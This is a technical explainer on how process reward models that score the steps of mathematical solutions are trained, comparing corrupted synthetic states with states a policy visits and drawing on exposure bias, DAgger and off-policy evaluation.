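# Training step-level judges on synthetic states versus the states a policy visits

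## How step-level judges are trained and where their training states come from

A step-level judge is a model that scores the intermediate steps of another model's work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution. Researchers usually call it a process reward model (PRM). Developers use these judges to choose among finished solutions, steer a solution as a model writes it, and supply rewards for further training.

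Training a step-level judge requires many partial solutions with a label on each step. Some developers create these by inserting mistakes into correct solutions. Others collect solutions from whatever capable model is available. The trained judge then scores the work of a model whose writing and mistakes may differ from anything in the training data. Whether this mismatch does much harm, and what corrects it, depends partly on how developers produced the data.

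### Policies, states and judges

The terms "policy," "state" and "trajectory" come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied them to language models in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. The policy is the model whose work is being judged, treated as a rule for choosing the next step. A state is the problem plus the work done so far. For a problem x and steps y₁, y₂, …, the state after step t is the prefix (x, y₁, …, y_t), and the policy picks step t+1 with a probability that depends on that prefix. A trajectory is the full sequence of states from the problem to the final answer.

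A visited state is one the policy reached by its own sampling. A synthetic state is one made by editing, masking or corrupting a finished output. Data are on-policy if they were sampled from the policy in question, and off-policy otherwise.

A small problem shows the difference. Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and the owner gives 7 pens away. How many remain?

| | Correct solution | Solution with an injected error | Solution with a natural error |
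|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 3 × 12 = 38 | 12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box |
| Step 2 | 36 − 7 = 29 | 36 − 7 = 29 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Answer | 29 | 29 | 15 |

The middle column shows an injected error, which someone made by overwriting one number in the correct solution. The error is visible in the solution itself because the product is false and the second line uses a 36 that appears nowhere above it. The right-hand column shows a natural error, which a model made while solving the problem. Both equations are true and the second uses the result of the first, so a judge has to go back to the problem to notice that 7 pens were removed in total, not 7 from each box.

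An outcome reward model scores only the final result. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, note that such judges are easier to train because comparing the result with the known answer supplies the label. This comparison labels the solution containing 3 × 12 = 38 a success despite the error. It labels the solution ending in 15 a failure but doesn't show where it failed. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, regard locating the mistake as the main advantage of step labels. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so learning where it is adds much more than learning that another solution failed.

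### What a score stands for

A step-level score of 0.9 can mean either that the step is probably correct, given the steps before it, or that the policy will probably reach the right answer if it continues from there. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve "process reward model" for a judge of the current step and call a predictor of future success a value model. Other papers use the term more loosely. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, acknowledge in a footnote that the term covers both, then define their own judge as a probability that the latest step is correct.

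The probability of reaching the correct answer from a state s, written V^π(s), depends on the policy π that continues from it as well as on the text of the state. For example, after the wrong step "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box", a small model that simply carries on has almost no chance of reaching the correct answer, 29, while a model that habitually rechecks its earlier lines may have a fair chance after the same wrong step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the targets for value functions in reinforcement learning usually come from the current policy and change as it changes. If a judge is trained once on a fixed dataset, its targets stay the same when the policy changes.

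Correctness can be defined without reference to a policy, but it is harder to define precisely than it seems. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) reports finding no formal definition in earlier work and proposes one with two axioms, which state that a solution's final answer is correct if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. It follows that a step counts as correct whenever at least one solution with the right answer contains it. The corrupted pen solution breaks the second axiom, since it contains 3 × 12 = 38 and still reaches the correct answer, 29. Models also write such solutions on their own, and Zhang and colleagues report that correct answers regularly rest on flawed steps.

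Some judges are trained to measure progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that labels each step with the sum of the current policy's success probability after the step and the gain in success probability that the step gives a separate reference policy.

### Where the states come from

Corruption is the cheapest way to get a mistake in a known place. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tried it while extending step-level judges from mathematics to subjects such as law and biology. They gave a complete, correct chain of reasoning to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, under a prompt that cast it as a philosopher with expertise in many fields. Each prompt listed two error types, drawn at random from a pool of five: contradicting an earlier step, bringing in something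 irrelevant, misstating a fact, assuming something false about the question, and misreading the information given. The model then had to produce, in order:

1. a summary of the reasoning in one or two sentences;
2. an account of how the reasoning at some step could naturally go wrong;
3. the type of error chosen;
4. the number of the step;
5. the false step itself, in the tone and style of its neighbours, so that it would seem "natural and believable";
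6. an explanation of the flaw.

This yielded 73,829 false steps. The prompt is much more careful than overwriting 36 with 38, and misreading the given information is the type of error that leads to 15 pens. But Zeng and colleagues saw no significant overall improvement from adding these steps and moved the experiment to an appendix. Their main judge's training data contain no injected errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, 16 times each, and the larger Llama model checked the 84,098 solutions that remained after filtering for the first bad step in each.

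Other corruption methods differ mainly in what happens after the false step. For *StructReward* (2026), a judge of reasoning about images and text, a strong model rewrites exactly one step of a correct solution, and automatic checks discard the sample if anything else changed. In the pens example, the false step would give 38, but the next step would still use 36. The corruption prompt in *EST-PRM* (2026), a stress test for judges, instead requires later steps to follow from the mistake, so the second line would become 38 − 7 = 31. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a stricter version for symbolic logic, in which a prover recomputes every step after the corrupted one. For most error types, the method also discards the sample if the supposedly false conclusion still follows from the earlier steps.

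Recomputing removes the jump from 38 to 36 but leaves the false product, 3 × 12 = 38, which a capable policy is unlikely to write. The clues available to the judge also depend on how much text it receives. A judge that scores each step from the prefix alone has only the false product as a clue when it scores the 38, because the 36 comes later. A judge that reads the whole solution before marking its steps can also use the 36.

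Developers can also build states without using any model's output. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated about a million steps from planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. At each state, their program draws random actions, scores them, and turns them into sentences. It then takes the best action, never one of the random ones, to reach the next state. Every mistake in the data therefore follows a series of correct steps, and the data contains no states with two or three accumulated mistakes, which a struggling policy often visits.

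The usual alternative is to have another model solve the problems. The errors are then natural, but they are that model's own. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained judges on solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and later used those judges to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller mathematics model. If the larger model never subtracts 7 from every box, its solutions won't include that mistake, however many the developers collect.

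Sampling states from the policy closes this gap, at least initially. Jiao and colleagues took intermediate states from their own policy's solutions and had it complete each one several times. In PRIME, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises, the judge keeps learning from the policy's new solutions and the correctness of their final answers, so its training states change as the policy does. Training examples can also be partly synthetic. *StructReward* corrupts solutions from the current policy by rewriting a step, so the steps before the mistake are on-policy, but the mistake itself is synthetic. For diffusion models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, the common synthetic state is a finished output with parts masked out.

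### Where the labels come from

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts training data by whether the labels come from human annotation, automated supervision, or a mixture of the two. This scheme does not specify which states were labeled, which is an independent choice. For example, people can label corrupted solutions, and a formal checker can label a policy's own mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, the best-known dataset with human labels, in 2023. They used a single generator built on GPT-4 to write step-by-step solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Human labellers, who had the final answer but no reference solution, marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the data, they chose among alternative next steps, but this proved slow and repetitive. The second phase ran in ten rounds.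 In each round, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, the current judge ranked them, and the labellers received the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. The team retrained the judge between rounds. After filtering, the dataset had about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The training states in PRM800K contain natural errors and were visited by the same generator whose solutions Lightman and colleagues used to test their judge. They are not a representative sample of that generator's solutions. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer, because the selection favoured mistakes the previous judge had missed. When a judge trained on PRM800K is used on another model, its training states are off-policy for that model.

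Labellers also stopped at the first negative step, and much of the later work has copied this. They therefore don't have to decide what "correct" means after a mistake, but the judge trains on no states beyond the first mistake. In the 15-pen solution, it would learn from "5 pens left in each box" but never from "3 × 5 = 15", although it has to score both when a policy writes them.

Human labelling on this scale was expensive, and within months *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with sampling. A model, called the completer, writes several continuations, or rollouts, from a state to a final answer. The number of correct rollouts gives the state's Monte Carlo label.

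Take the state after the correct step 3 × 12 = 36, and suppose the completer writes eight rollouts. Six subtract 7 and reach 29. Two subtract 7 for every box and reach 15. The label is 6/8 = 0.75. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two standard formulas, for K rollouts:

- soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the correct answer) / K
- hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

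Here the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) points out that the soft label is an unbiased estimate of the completer's success probability. With only eight rollouts the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true value is 0.75. The hard label is biased toward 1. If the completer recovers from the mistaken "5 pens left in each box" one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts reaches 29, and the wrong step is labeled 1, is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

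The 0.75 also depends on the completer. The step is correct, and a better completer would have scored eight out of eight. Monte Carlo labels therefore measure the completer's probability of success, and developers who train a judge of correctness on them are using that probability as a proxy for correctness.

Wang and colleagues generated the *Math-Shepherd* solutions with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they first trained briefly on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sampled 15 solutions per problem from each model and removed duplicates. A separate model, LLemma-7B, then wrote eight rollouts from each step. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Wang and colleagues trained the judges on the hard labels, largely because those fit an ordinary language-model training setup without changes. The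 judges then scored policies with up to 70 billion parameters. One score could therefore involve a model that wrote the training solution, a second that wrote the rollouts used to label it, and a third whose solution was being scored.

The resulting judge beat one trained on PRM800K when tested on MATH. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and the solutions being scored, which came from LLaMA-based models, and partly to having four times as much data. The labels also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the states.

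Another language model can label the steps directly. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times without the reference answer, and in their best-performing variant took a majority vote on every step. Zeng and colleagues included the correct answer in the labelling prompt. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if a language model and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of their data. The accuracy of these label sources becomes important when judges score unfamiliar models.

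Formal checkers are the strictest label source. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes labels from Z3 and Isabelle, two tools that check logical steps mechanically. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean. A Claude model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each step with a formal version. Lean checks the formal steps in order, and each result becomes the label of the original step. The first failing step and all later steps are marked incorrect. A second model removes failures caused only by syntax. The proof writer never receives Lean's output, because it would then repair its mistakes or give up, and the dataset would lose those natural errors. The dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps, and the judge trained on it works without any formal text.

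| Data | Source of the solutions | Source of the labels | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | one GPT-4-based generator | people | correctness of the step |
| Math-Shepherd | 7B and 13B models | rollouts by LLemma-7B | whether LLemma-7B can still succeed |
| VersaPRM, main data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | correctness of the step |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-32B, repeated checks | correctness of the step |
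| LeanPRM | Claude models | Lean | correctness of the step |
| Planning puzzles | a program | a planner | value of the action to a perfect planner |

For the puzzles in the last row, Pisano and Navigli give an impossible action 0, a dead end 0.25, a step that forces backtracking 0.5, a valid detour 0.75 and an optimal action 1. These labels are exact, but they describe what a flawless planner could still do after the action, which may be only weakly related to a fallible policy's chances of solving the puzzle.

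### How developers use the scores

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N complete solutions, and the judge picks one after each solution's step scores are combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest. The choice matters for long solutions. For example, ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. The judge scores solutions only after the policy has finished writing them, so it doesn't affect which states arise, but it can still choose a bad solution. A judge that has learned to look for false sums and mismatched numbers may well score the tidy solution ending in 15 above a clumsier one ending in 29.

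Step-by-step search uses the judge earlier, while solutions are still partial. In the version of beam search that Zeng and colleagues describe, the policy samples N first steps, the search keeps the N/M that the judge scores highest, and the policy writes M continuations of each. With N = 8 and M = 4, the search keeps two partial solutions each round. The judge's scores therefore determine which states the policy visits next. If the judge scores "5 pens left in each box" above the correct first steps, the search may discard every correct one before the second step.

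In reinforcement learning, the judge's score becomes a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after each step using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. One reward that Rahman and colleagues tested is 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct plus 0.6 times the judge's overall verdict, which is 1 or 0. A two-step solution with one step marked correct and a negative verdict would earn 0.2. Each update changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so a judge whose training data matched the policy at the start can be off-policy by the end of the run.

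## Exposure bias and the cost of unfamiliar states

A judge trained on off-policy states faces a problem already known in text generation. Language models learn to predict the next word of texts that people wrote, but in use they have to continue texts they produced themselves, including their own mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Research on exposure bias, and on the same problem in robot control, predicts how much harm unfamiliar states can do. For judges, the harm depends heavily on whether their scores affect which state comes next.

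### Scheduled sampling and its labels

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had described the problem a few months earlier and proposed a remedy. In scheduled sampling, a biased coin flip determines at each training step whether the model receives the true previous word or one it generated. At first the model nearly always receives the true word, and generated words become more common as training goes on. Whichever word it receives, the model is trained to predict the next word of the reference text.

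Bengio and colleagues tested this on image captions. They also tried mixing in random words from the whole vocabulary, so their experiment was an early comparison of synthetic states with visited ones. BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure overlap with captions written by people.

| Words mixed into the training history | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| the model's own words, increasingly often | 30.6 | 92.1 |
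| the model's own words, always | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Corruption with random words gave more than half of the improvement that the model's own words gave on CIDEr, but less than a quarter of it on BLEU-4. The differences are small and come from a single set of 5,000 images.

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that scheduled sampling can train a model on the wrong target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is the reference's fifth word, so the model is trained to write "walk" again.

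In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) proved that unlimited data would not remove this flaw. In a simple example, every training text is either AA or BB, with equal frequency. When the model generates the first letter, that letter is unrelated to the text that supplies the target, so the target is A half the time whatever came first. A model trained only on such examples learns to ignore the first letter. With an even mix of true and generated first letters, it learns to predict A after A 75% of the time, when the correct figure is 100%. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had worked in practice partly because training stopped before the model learned this behavior.

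The same thing can happen to a judge if developers put visited states into its training data but keep labels made for other states. In the pens problem, suppose someone replaces the first step of the correct solution with the policy's own "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box". If the second step, 36 − 7 = 29, keeps its old label of "correct", the judge learns to approve a step that uses 36 even though no earlier step calculated it. Enough examples like this would teach the judge to ignore the earlier steps when it scores a line.

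### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's decisions from recordings. Language modelling is one case, with the writer of the training text as the expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at an average rate of e per step, measured on the states the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell that the learner's extra cost is at most T²e. The reasoning, for an expert that always makes the same decision in the same state, is:

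1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert, so the measured error rate applies.
2. Over T steps, the chance of making any mistake is therefore at most Te.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be in states it never trained on, where e guarantees nothing. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, for a total of up to T.
4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives Te × T = T²e.

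With e = 0.01 and T = 50, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.5 and the extra cost is at most 25. A learner reaches a cost of 25 only if all its errors fall on the first step. If it errs there half the time and nowhere else on the expert's states, its average error rate is still 0.01, but half of its runs could go wrong from start to finish. If the errors are independent and spread evenly, the expected cost is about 11 for a learner that never recovers from a mistake, and lower for one that does.

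The figure of 25 also depends on counting errors at every step. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a failed solution counts as one error, however many of its lines are wrong. By the same argument, the success probability then falls by at most Te, or 0.5.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's decisions in the states the learner reaches:

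1. Train the learner on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Run the learner and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep the version that performs best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in early rounds, which stops a weak learner from filling the dataset with states a better one would never visit.

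The error rate e now describes the learner's own states, so it still applies after a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. Each step then adds at most e × u, and the whole task at most uTe. When the expert can repair any mistake with a loss of only one step, u is 1 and the bound for e = 0.01 and T = 50 is 0.5. When mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 25. The full theorem adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

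Comparing 0.5 with 25 assumes that e is the same in both cases. DAgger's learner has to match the expert across a wider range of states, so its error rate may be higher. At e = 0.05, DAgger's bound would be 2.5.

DAgger also needs an expert who can answer in any state the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues used a person for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for *Super Mario Bros.* *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to searches that gather evidence over several steps, where every state can be labeled automatically from the known set of relevant passages. Step-level judges rarely have such a convenient expert. The DAgger variants closest to step-level judging are AggreVaTe and LOLS, which label a state with the loss that results from continuing from it. In AggreVaTe the expert continues from the state, so the label measures how well the expert would do from there,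 just as a Monte Carlo label measures how well the completer would do.

### When plain imitation is enough

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, presents the gap between T² and T as a warning about any policy trained on fixed data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is often avoidable without collecting new states. Their main result covers an expert that always makes the same decision in the same state, and a model that can reproduce this expert exactly. The model must also train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's extra cost is then at most

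8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward at stake, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded trajectories. The length T doesn't appear. It can return through |Π| if the model uses separate parameters for each step, but language models use the same parameters throughout.

The T²e theorem still holds, but its bound is looser because it adds up errors step by step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces that chance at a rate that doesn't depend on length. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on this for every class of policies. In their experiments, imitators of a simulated walker and an Atari player got no worse as runs grew longer. An imitator that had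 to close brackets in the right order got worse, which they attribute to the expert's task becoming more complex with length.

The requirement that the model can reproduce the expert exactly is strong, and it fails when, for example, a small model learns from a much more capable one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that next-token training can then do worse than the best model of that size by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. The same limit applies to interactive methods that minimise a sum of per-step losses, so collecting the learner's own states doesn't fully solve the problem either.

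Even where the conditions of Foster and colleagues hold, their guarantee doesn't carry over to judges. A good imitator stays among familiar states because it behaves like the expert, but a judge doesn't influence the solutions it receives. Training the judge further on Qwen2.5-14B's solutions won't make a different policy write like Qwen2.5-14B. Only the part about exactness carries over. A judge that had learned the true rule for correctness would be right on every state, wherever its training data came from. The source of the data does matter for a judge that has learned a shortcut, such as looking for false products.

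### How far language models drift

These theorems don't establish how much a real language model's own mistakes degrade its later output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text to continue, then compared the next 20 words. By standard overlap scores, quality was about 1% lower when the model continued its own text, and the gap didn't grow as the history lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of the real text lowered quality by 6% to 10%. When the model kept writing after a shuffled passage, most of the damage faded, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

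A second measure was the error in the model's next-word probabilities, treating a larger model's probabilities as the true ones. This error rose by 1% to 3% when the model was given its own text as context, and by almost 90% when it was given shuffled text. Artificially corrupted text was therefore a poor substitute for the model's own, and developers who train a judge on corrupted states risk a similar mismatch with the states a policy visits.

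Self-recovery is less reassuring for reasoning, however, because overlap scores don't measure correctness. If a solution wrongly states "5 pens left in each box", then "3 × 5 = 15" is a fluent continuation that carries the error forward.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found more error accumulation over longer texts. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to 512 tokens, and compared its predictions with those of the expert, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They calculated how far the total error exceeded Te, the total expected if errors didn't accumulate. The excess was 61% when the model always chose the most likely next token and 39% with ordinary sampling. Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic, but even the 61% excess is a total of only 1.61 times Te, while the quadratic bound at 512 tokens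 is 512 times Te.

The two results are compatible because He et al. used ordinary sampling and mostly short histories, while Arora et al. added up error over several hundred tokens. Arora et al. also found that perplexity, the usual test of a language model on given text, tracked average error per step almost perfectly (correlation 0.9997) but accumulated error only weakly (0.40). Testing a judge on held-out examples from its own dataset has the same weakness, because all the states come from the source it trained on.

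*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that on long tasks with definite right answers, language models are more likely to err when their earlier errors are in the context. Prompting them to check their work didn't fully fix this. Removing older turns from the context helped considerably, but that works only when later steps don't depend on those turns. If one mistake makes another more likely, judges will often have to evaluate states with several mistakes. Neither PRM800K nor data with single injected errors covers such states.

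Exposure bias can also affect the model doing the scoring. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examined a teacher model that scored a student model's reasoning token by token. The teacher's predictions on the student's text diverged from its predictions on its own text, and the gap widened with length. The teacher also consistently gave low probabilities to the student's tokens, which left little useful positive feedback. A judge trained on a strong model's solutions and then used on a weaker policy is in a close to identical position. The problem also complicates the figures from Arora and colleagues, because their stand-in expert scored text unlike its training text.

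### When scores decide the next state

In best-of-N selection, the judge scores solutions after the policy has generated them, so its errors can't change which states the policy visits. The errors therefore add up over the steps without compounding. If the judge is wrong on 1% of the policy's states, a 50-step solution receives 0.5 wrong scores on average.

Unfamiliar states still matter because developers usually measure the 1% error rate on the judge's training distribution. Suppose a tenth of the policy's states are of a kind missing from the training data, and the judge is wrong on all of them. Its error rate rises to about 11%, or 5.5 wrong scores per solution. Off-policy evaluation uses importance weights to describe this kind of gap between the training distribution and the states the policy visits. The number of wrong scores is still proportional to the solution's length, but a single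 wrong score can change which solution ranks first, especially when developers rank solutions by their lowest step score.

In beam search, the judge's scores decide which partial solutions continue, and therefore which states it scores next. The policy and judge together are the learner, and the same search with a perfect judge is the expert. The four-step argument for T²e then applies. The judge's measured error rate holds until its first wrong selection, after which the search may enter states that the judge never trained on. Over 50 rounds with an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 25 wrong selections. Keeping several partial solutions makes recovery easier, since only one good candidate has to survive. The counterpart of DAgger would be to run the search with the current judge, label the states it reaches, and retrain the judge.

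*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analysed a related method that chooses each step with probability proportional to the policy's probability times the judge's score. If the scores are exact success probabilities, the method produces only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the policy, but this can fail when the scores have small errors.

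In one example, the policy writes random strings of a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the judge's score is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. The method then picks the letter a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This has little effect over 50 letters, but over 10,000 the method's strings barely overlap with the ones it should produce. The strings are all still correct, but they are less varied. This damage grows with the square root of the length, much more slowly than the T² bound.

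A second example is a judge whose scores lag one step behind. In the pens problem, it would give "5 pens left in each box" the same score as a correct first step, and would give the low score only at the next step, "3 × 5 = 15". All candidates for the next step therefore get the same score, so the method does no better than the policy alone.

The late score is still useful if the method can go back. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues therefore proposed VGB, which either adds a step or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the judge's scores. If the scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor and a program can check the final answer, VGB produces finished solutions in proportions arbitrarily close to the right ones, whatever their length. Its running time, however, grows with the cube of the length in the basic version and the square in an improved one. Sampling whole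 solutions and discarding the wrong ones needs no step-level judge, but if each of 50 steps has an even chance of being right, it takes about 10¹⁵ attempts to get one correct solution.

They also proved that a judge with a small average error on the policy's ordinary states can still be useless for guiding any efficient method. Their guarantee for VGB requires a small average error on the states that lead to correct solutions, and these may be rare on hard problems. If only one in 1,000 of the policy's states leads to a correct solution, a judge could be wrong about all of these states and still be 99.9% accurate. Training a judge on the policy's own states therefore doesn't ensure that it can guide a search towards better states.

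In reinforcement learning, the loop runs through policy updates, which move the policy towards states that the judge overrates. Retraining the judge on the new states follows DAgger's pattern. DAgger's expert stays the same, so its answers from early rounds remain valid and the dataset can keep growing. Labels for the correctness of a step also remain valid, but labels for the policy's success probability go out of date whenever the policy changes, even for states that it still visits.

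## Off-policy evaluation applied to step-level judges

Off-policy evaluation, the branch of reinforcement learning that estimates how one policy would perform from data gathered by another, offers tools for two separate problems with step-level judges, and fixing one may not fix the other. In a state mismatch, the judge was trained on prefixes that the deployed policy rarely or never writes. In a label mismatch, the judge's training labels give the success probability of a different policy, such as an earlier version of the deployed one.

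If a developer collects prefixes from the deployed policy and has a stronger model complete them, the training states match those the policy visits, but the labels reflect the stronger model's ability to finish the solutions. If the deployed policy instead completes prefixes from another model's solutions, only the labels match. The *Math-Shepherd* judges had both mismatches when they scored a 70-billion-parameter policy, because other models had written and completed the training solutions.

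### Splitting a judge's error in two

Let r(s) be the judge's score for a state s, L the policy whose rollouts produced the labels, and D the deployed policy. The score's error as a forecast for D is r(s) − V^D(s). Subtracting V^L(s) and adding it back changes nothing, which gives the identity that Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use to separate two sources of error:

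r(s) − V^D(s) = [r(s) − V^L(s)] + [V^L(s) − V^D(s)]

The first bracket is the judge's prediction error under the labelling policy, which Qiao and colleagues call PRM uncertainty. The second is the gap between the two policies' chances of success, which they call policy uncertainty. They propose a Bayesian correction that lowers scores to offset policy uncertainty.

Suppose a strong model completes a prefix correctly 80% of the time and a weak model does so 30% of the time. A judge that perfectly predicts the strong model's success rate scores the prefix 0.8. The first bracket is then zero, but the score overstates the weak model's success rate by 0.5, and more data with the same kind of label won't reduce that gap. A less accurate judge that scores the prefix 0.6 overstates the weak model's rate by only 0.3, because its error of −0.2 cancels part of the gap. Making a judge more accurate on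 its own labels can therefore make it less accurate for the policy that uses it.

The state mismatch affects the first bracket. The identity holds at every state, but a judge's prediction error can be small on its training states and large on the states D visits.

A constant gap of 0.5 wouldn't change the choices made by best-of-N or beam search, since both only compare scores. A gap that varies can change them. Suppose the strong model succeeds 80% of the time from prefix A and 70% from prefix B, while the weak model succeeds 30% of the time from A and 60% from B. This could happen if A begins a short, tricky argument and B a long, routine one. A perfect judge of the strong model would pick A, from which the weak model is half as likely to succeed as from B.

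The gap is zero once the solution contains its final answer, because neither policy has any steps left to choose. Best-of-N therefore avoids the label mismatch if it ranks solutions only by the score of the last state. Ranking by the lowest step score or the product of the step scores reintroduces the gaps at earlier states. Beam search has to compare unfinished prefixes, where the gap can be large.

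Step correctness has no such gap, because whether 3 × 12 = 36 is a correct step doesn't depend on which model writes the next line. For a judge of correctness, a single target c(s) replaces both V^L(s) and V^D(s), so the second bracket disappears. The remaining error, r(s) − c(s), can still come from unfamiliar states or labelling mistakes.

The continuing policy matters again if developers use Monte Carlo labels as a stand-in for correctness, or read a correctness score as a forecast.

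### How far training accuracy carries over

Coverage determines how much a judge's accuracy on its training states guarantees about visited ones. Write d_train(s) for the probability of a state in the training distribution and d_visit(s) for its probability among the states the deployed policy visits. Let err(s) be 1 where the judge is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let C be the largest value of d_visit(s)/d_train(s). Then:

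1. The error rate on visited states is the sum of d_visit(s) × err(s) over all states.
2. Multiplying and dividing by d_train(s) turns each term into d_train(s) × [d_visit(s)/d_train(s)] × err(s).
3. The ratio in brackets is never more than C, so the sum is at most C times the error rate on training states.

If a judge has an error rate of 4% on training states and the density ratio is at most 5, the judge can be wrong on up to 20% of visited states. The error rate reaches 20% only if all the judge's errors fall on states that the policy visits five times as often as the training source does. If the errors were unrelated to the ratio, the rate would stay at 4%. Judges trained on injected errors may well be closer to the worst case, since natural errors are rarer in their training data and harder to catch for a judge that has learned to look for false sums.

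For a state with zero probability under the training source, the ratio is infinite, so there is no finite bound. A program that overwrites numbers in correct solutions will never produce "12 − 7 = 5 pens left in each box", so a judge could always be wrong on this state even if it is right on every training state. Steps after the first mistake have the same problem in PRM800K, which leaves them unlabelled.

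The ratio concerns the process that generated the data. Almost every long prefix is new, word for word, so a visited state's absence from the particular sample a developer collected means little. The 4% must be measured on held-out examples, because a judge can memorise its training set. The bound doesn't account for anything the judge has learned that applies to new states, so it limits the possible damage without predicting how much will occur.

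### Importance weighting

If the training source produces the states the policy visits, but too rarely, developers can count those examples more heavily. They multiply each example's error by its importance weight, d_visit(s)/d_train(s). The weighted average over training examples then equals, in expectation, the average error on visited states. Developers can also use these weights in the training loss.

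When a language model wrote the training solutions, the weight of a prefix is a product of per-step ratios, as in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015). Each ratio is the probability that the target policy would take the step, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. Over 50 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 117, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.005, so the first trajectory counts almost 23,000 times as much as the second.

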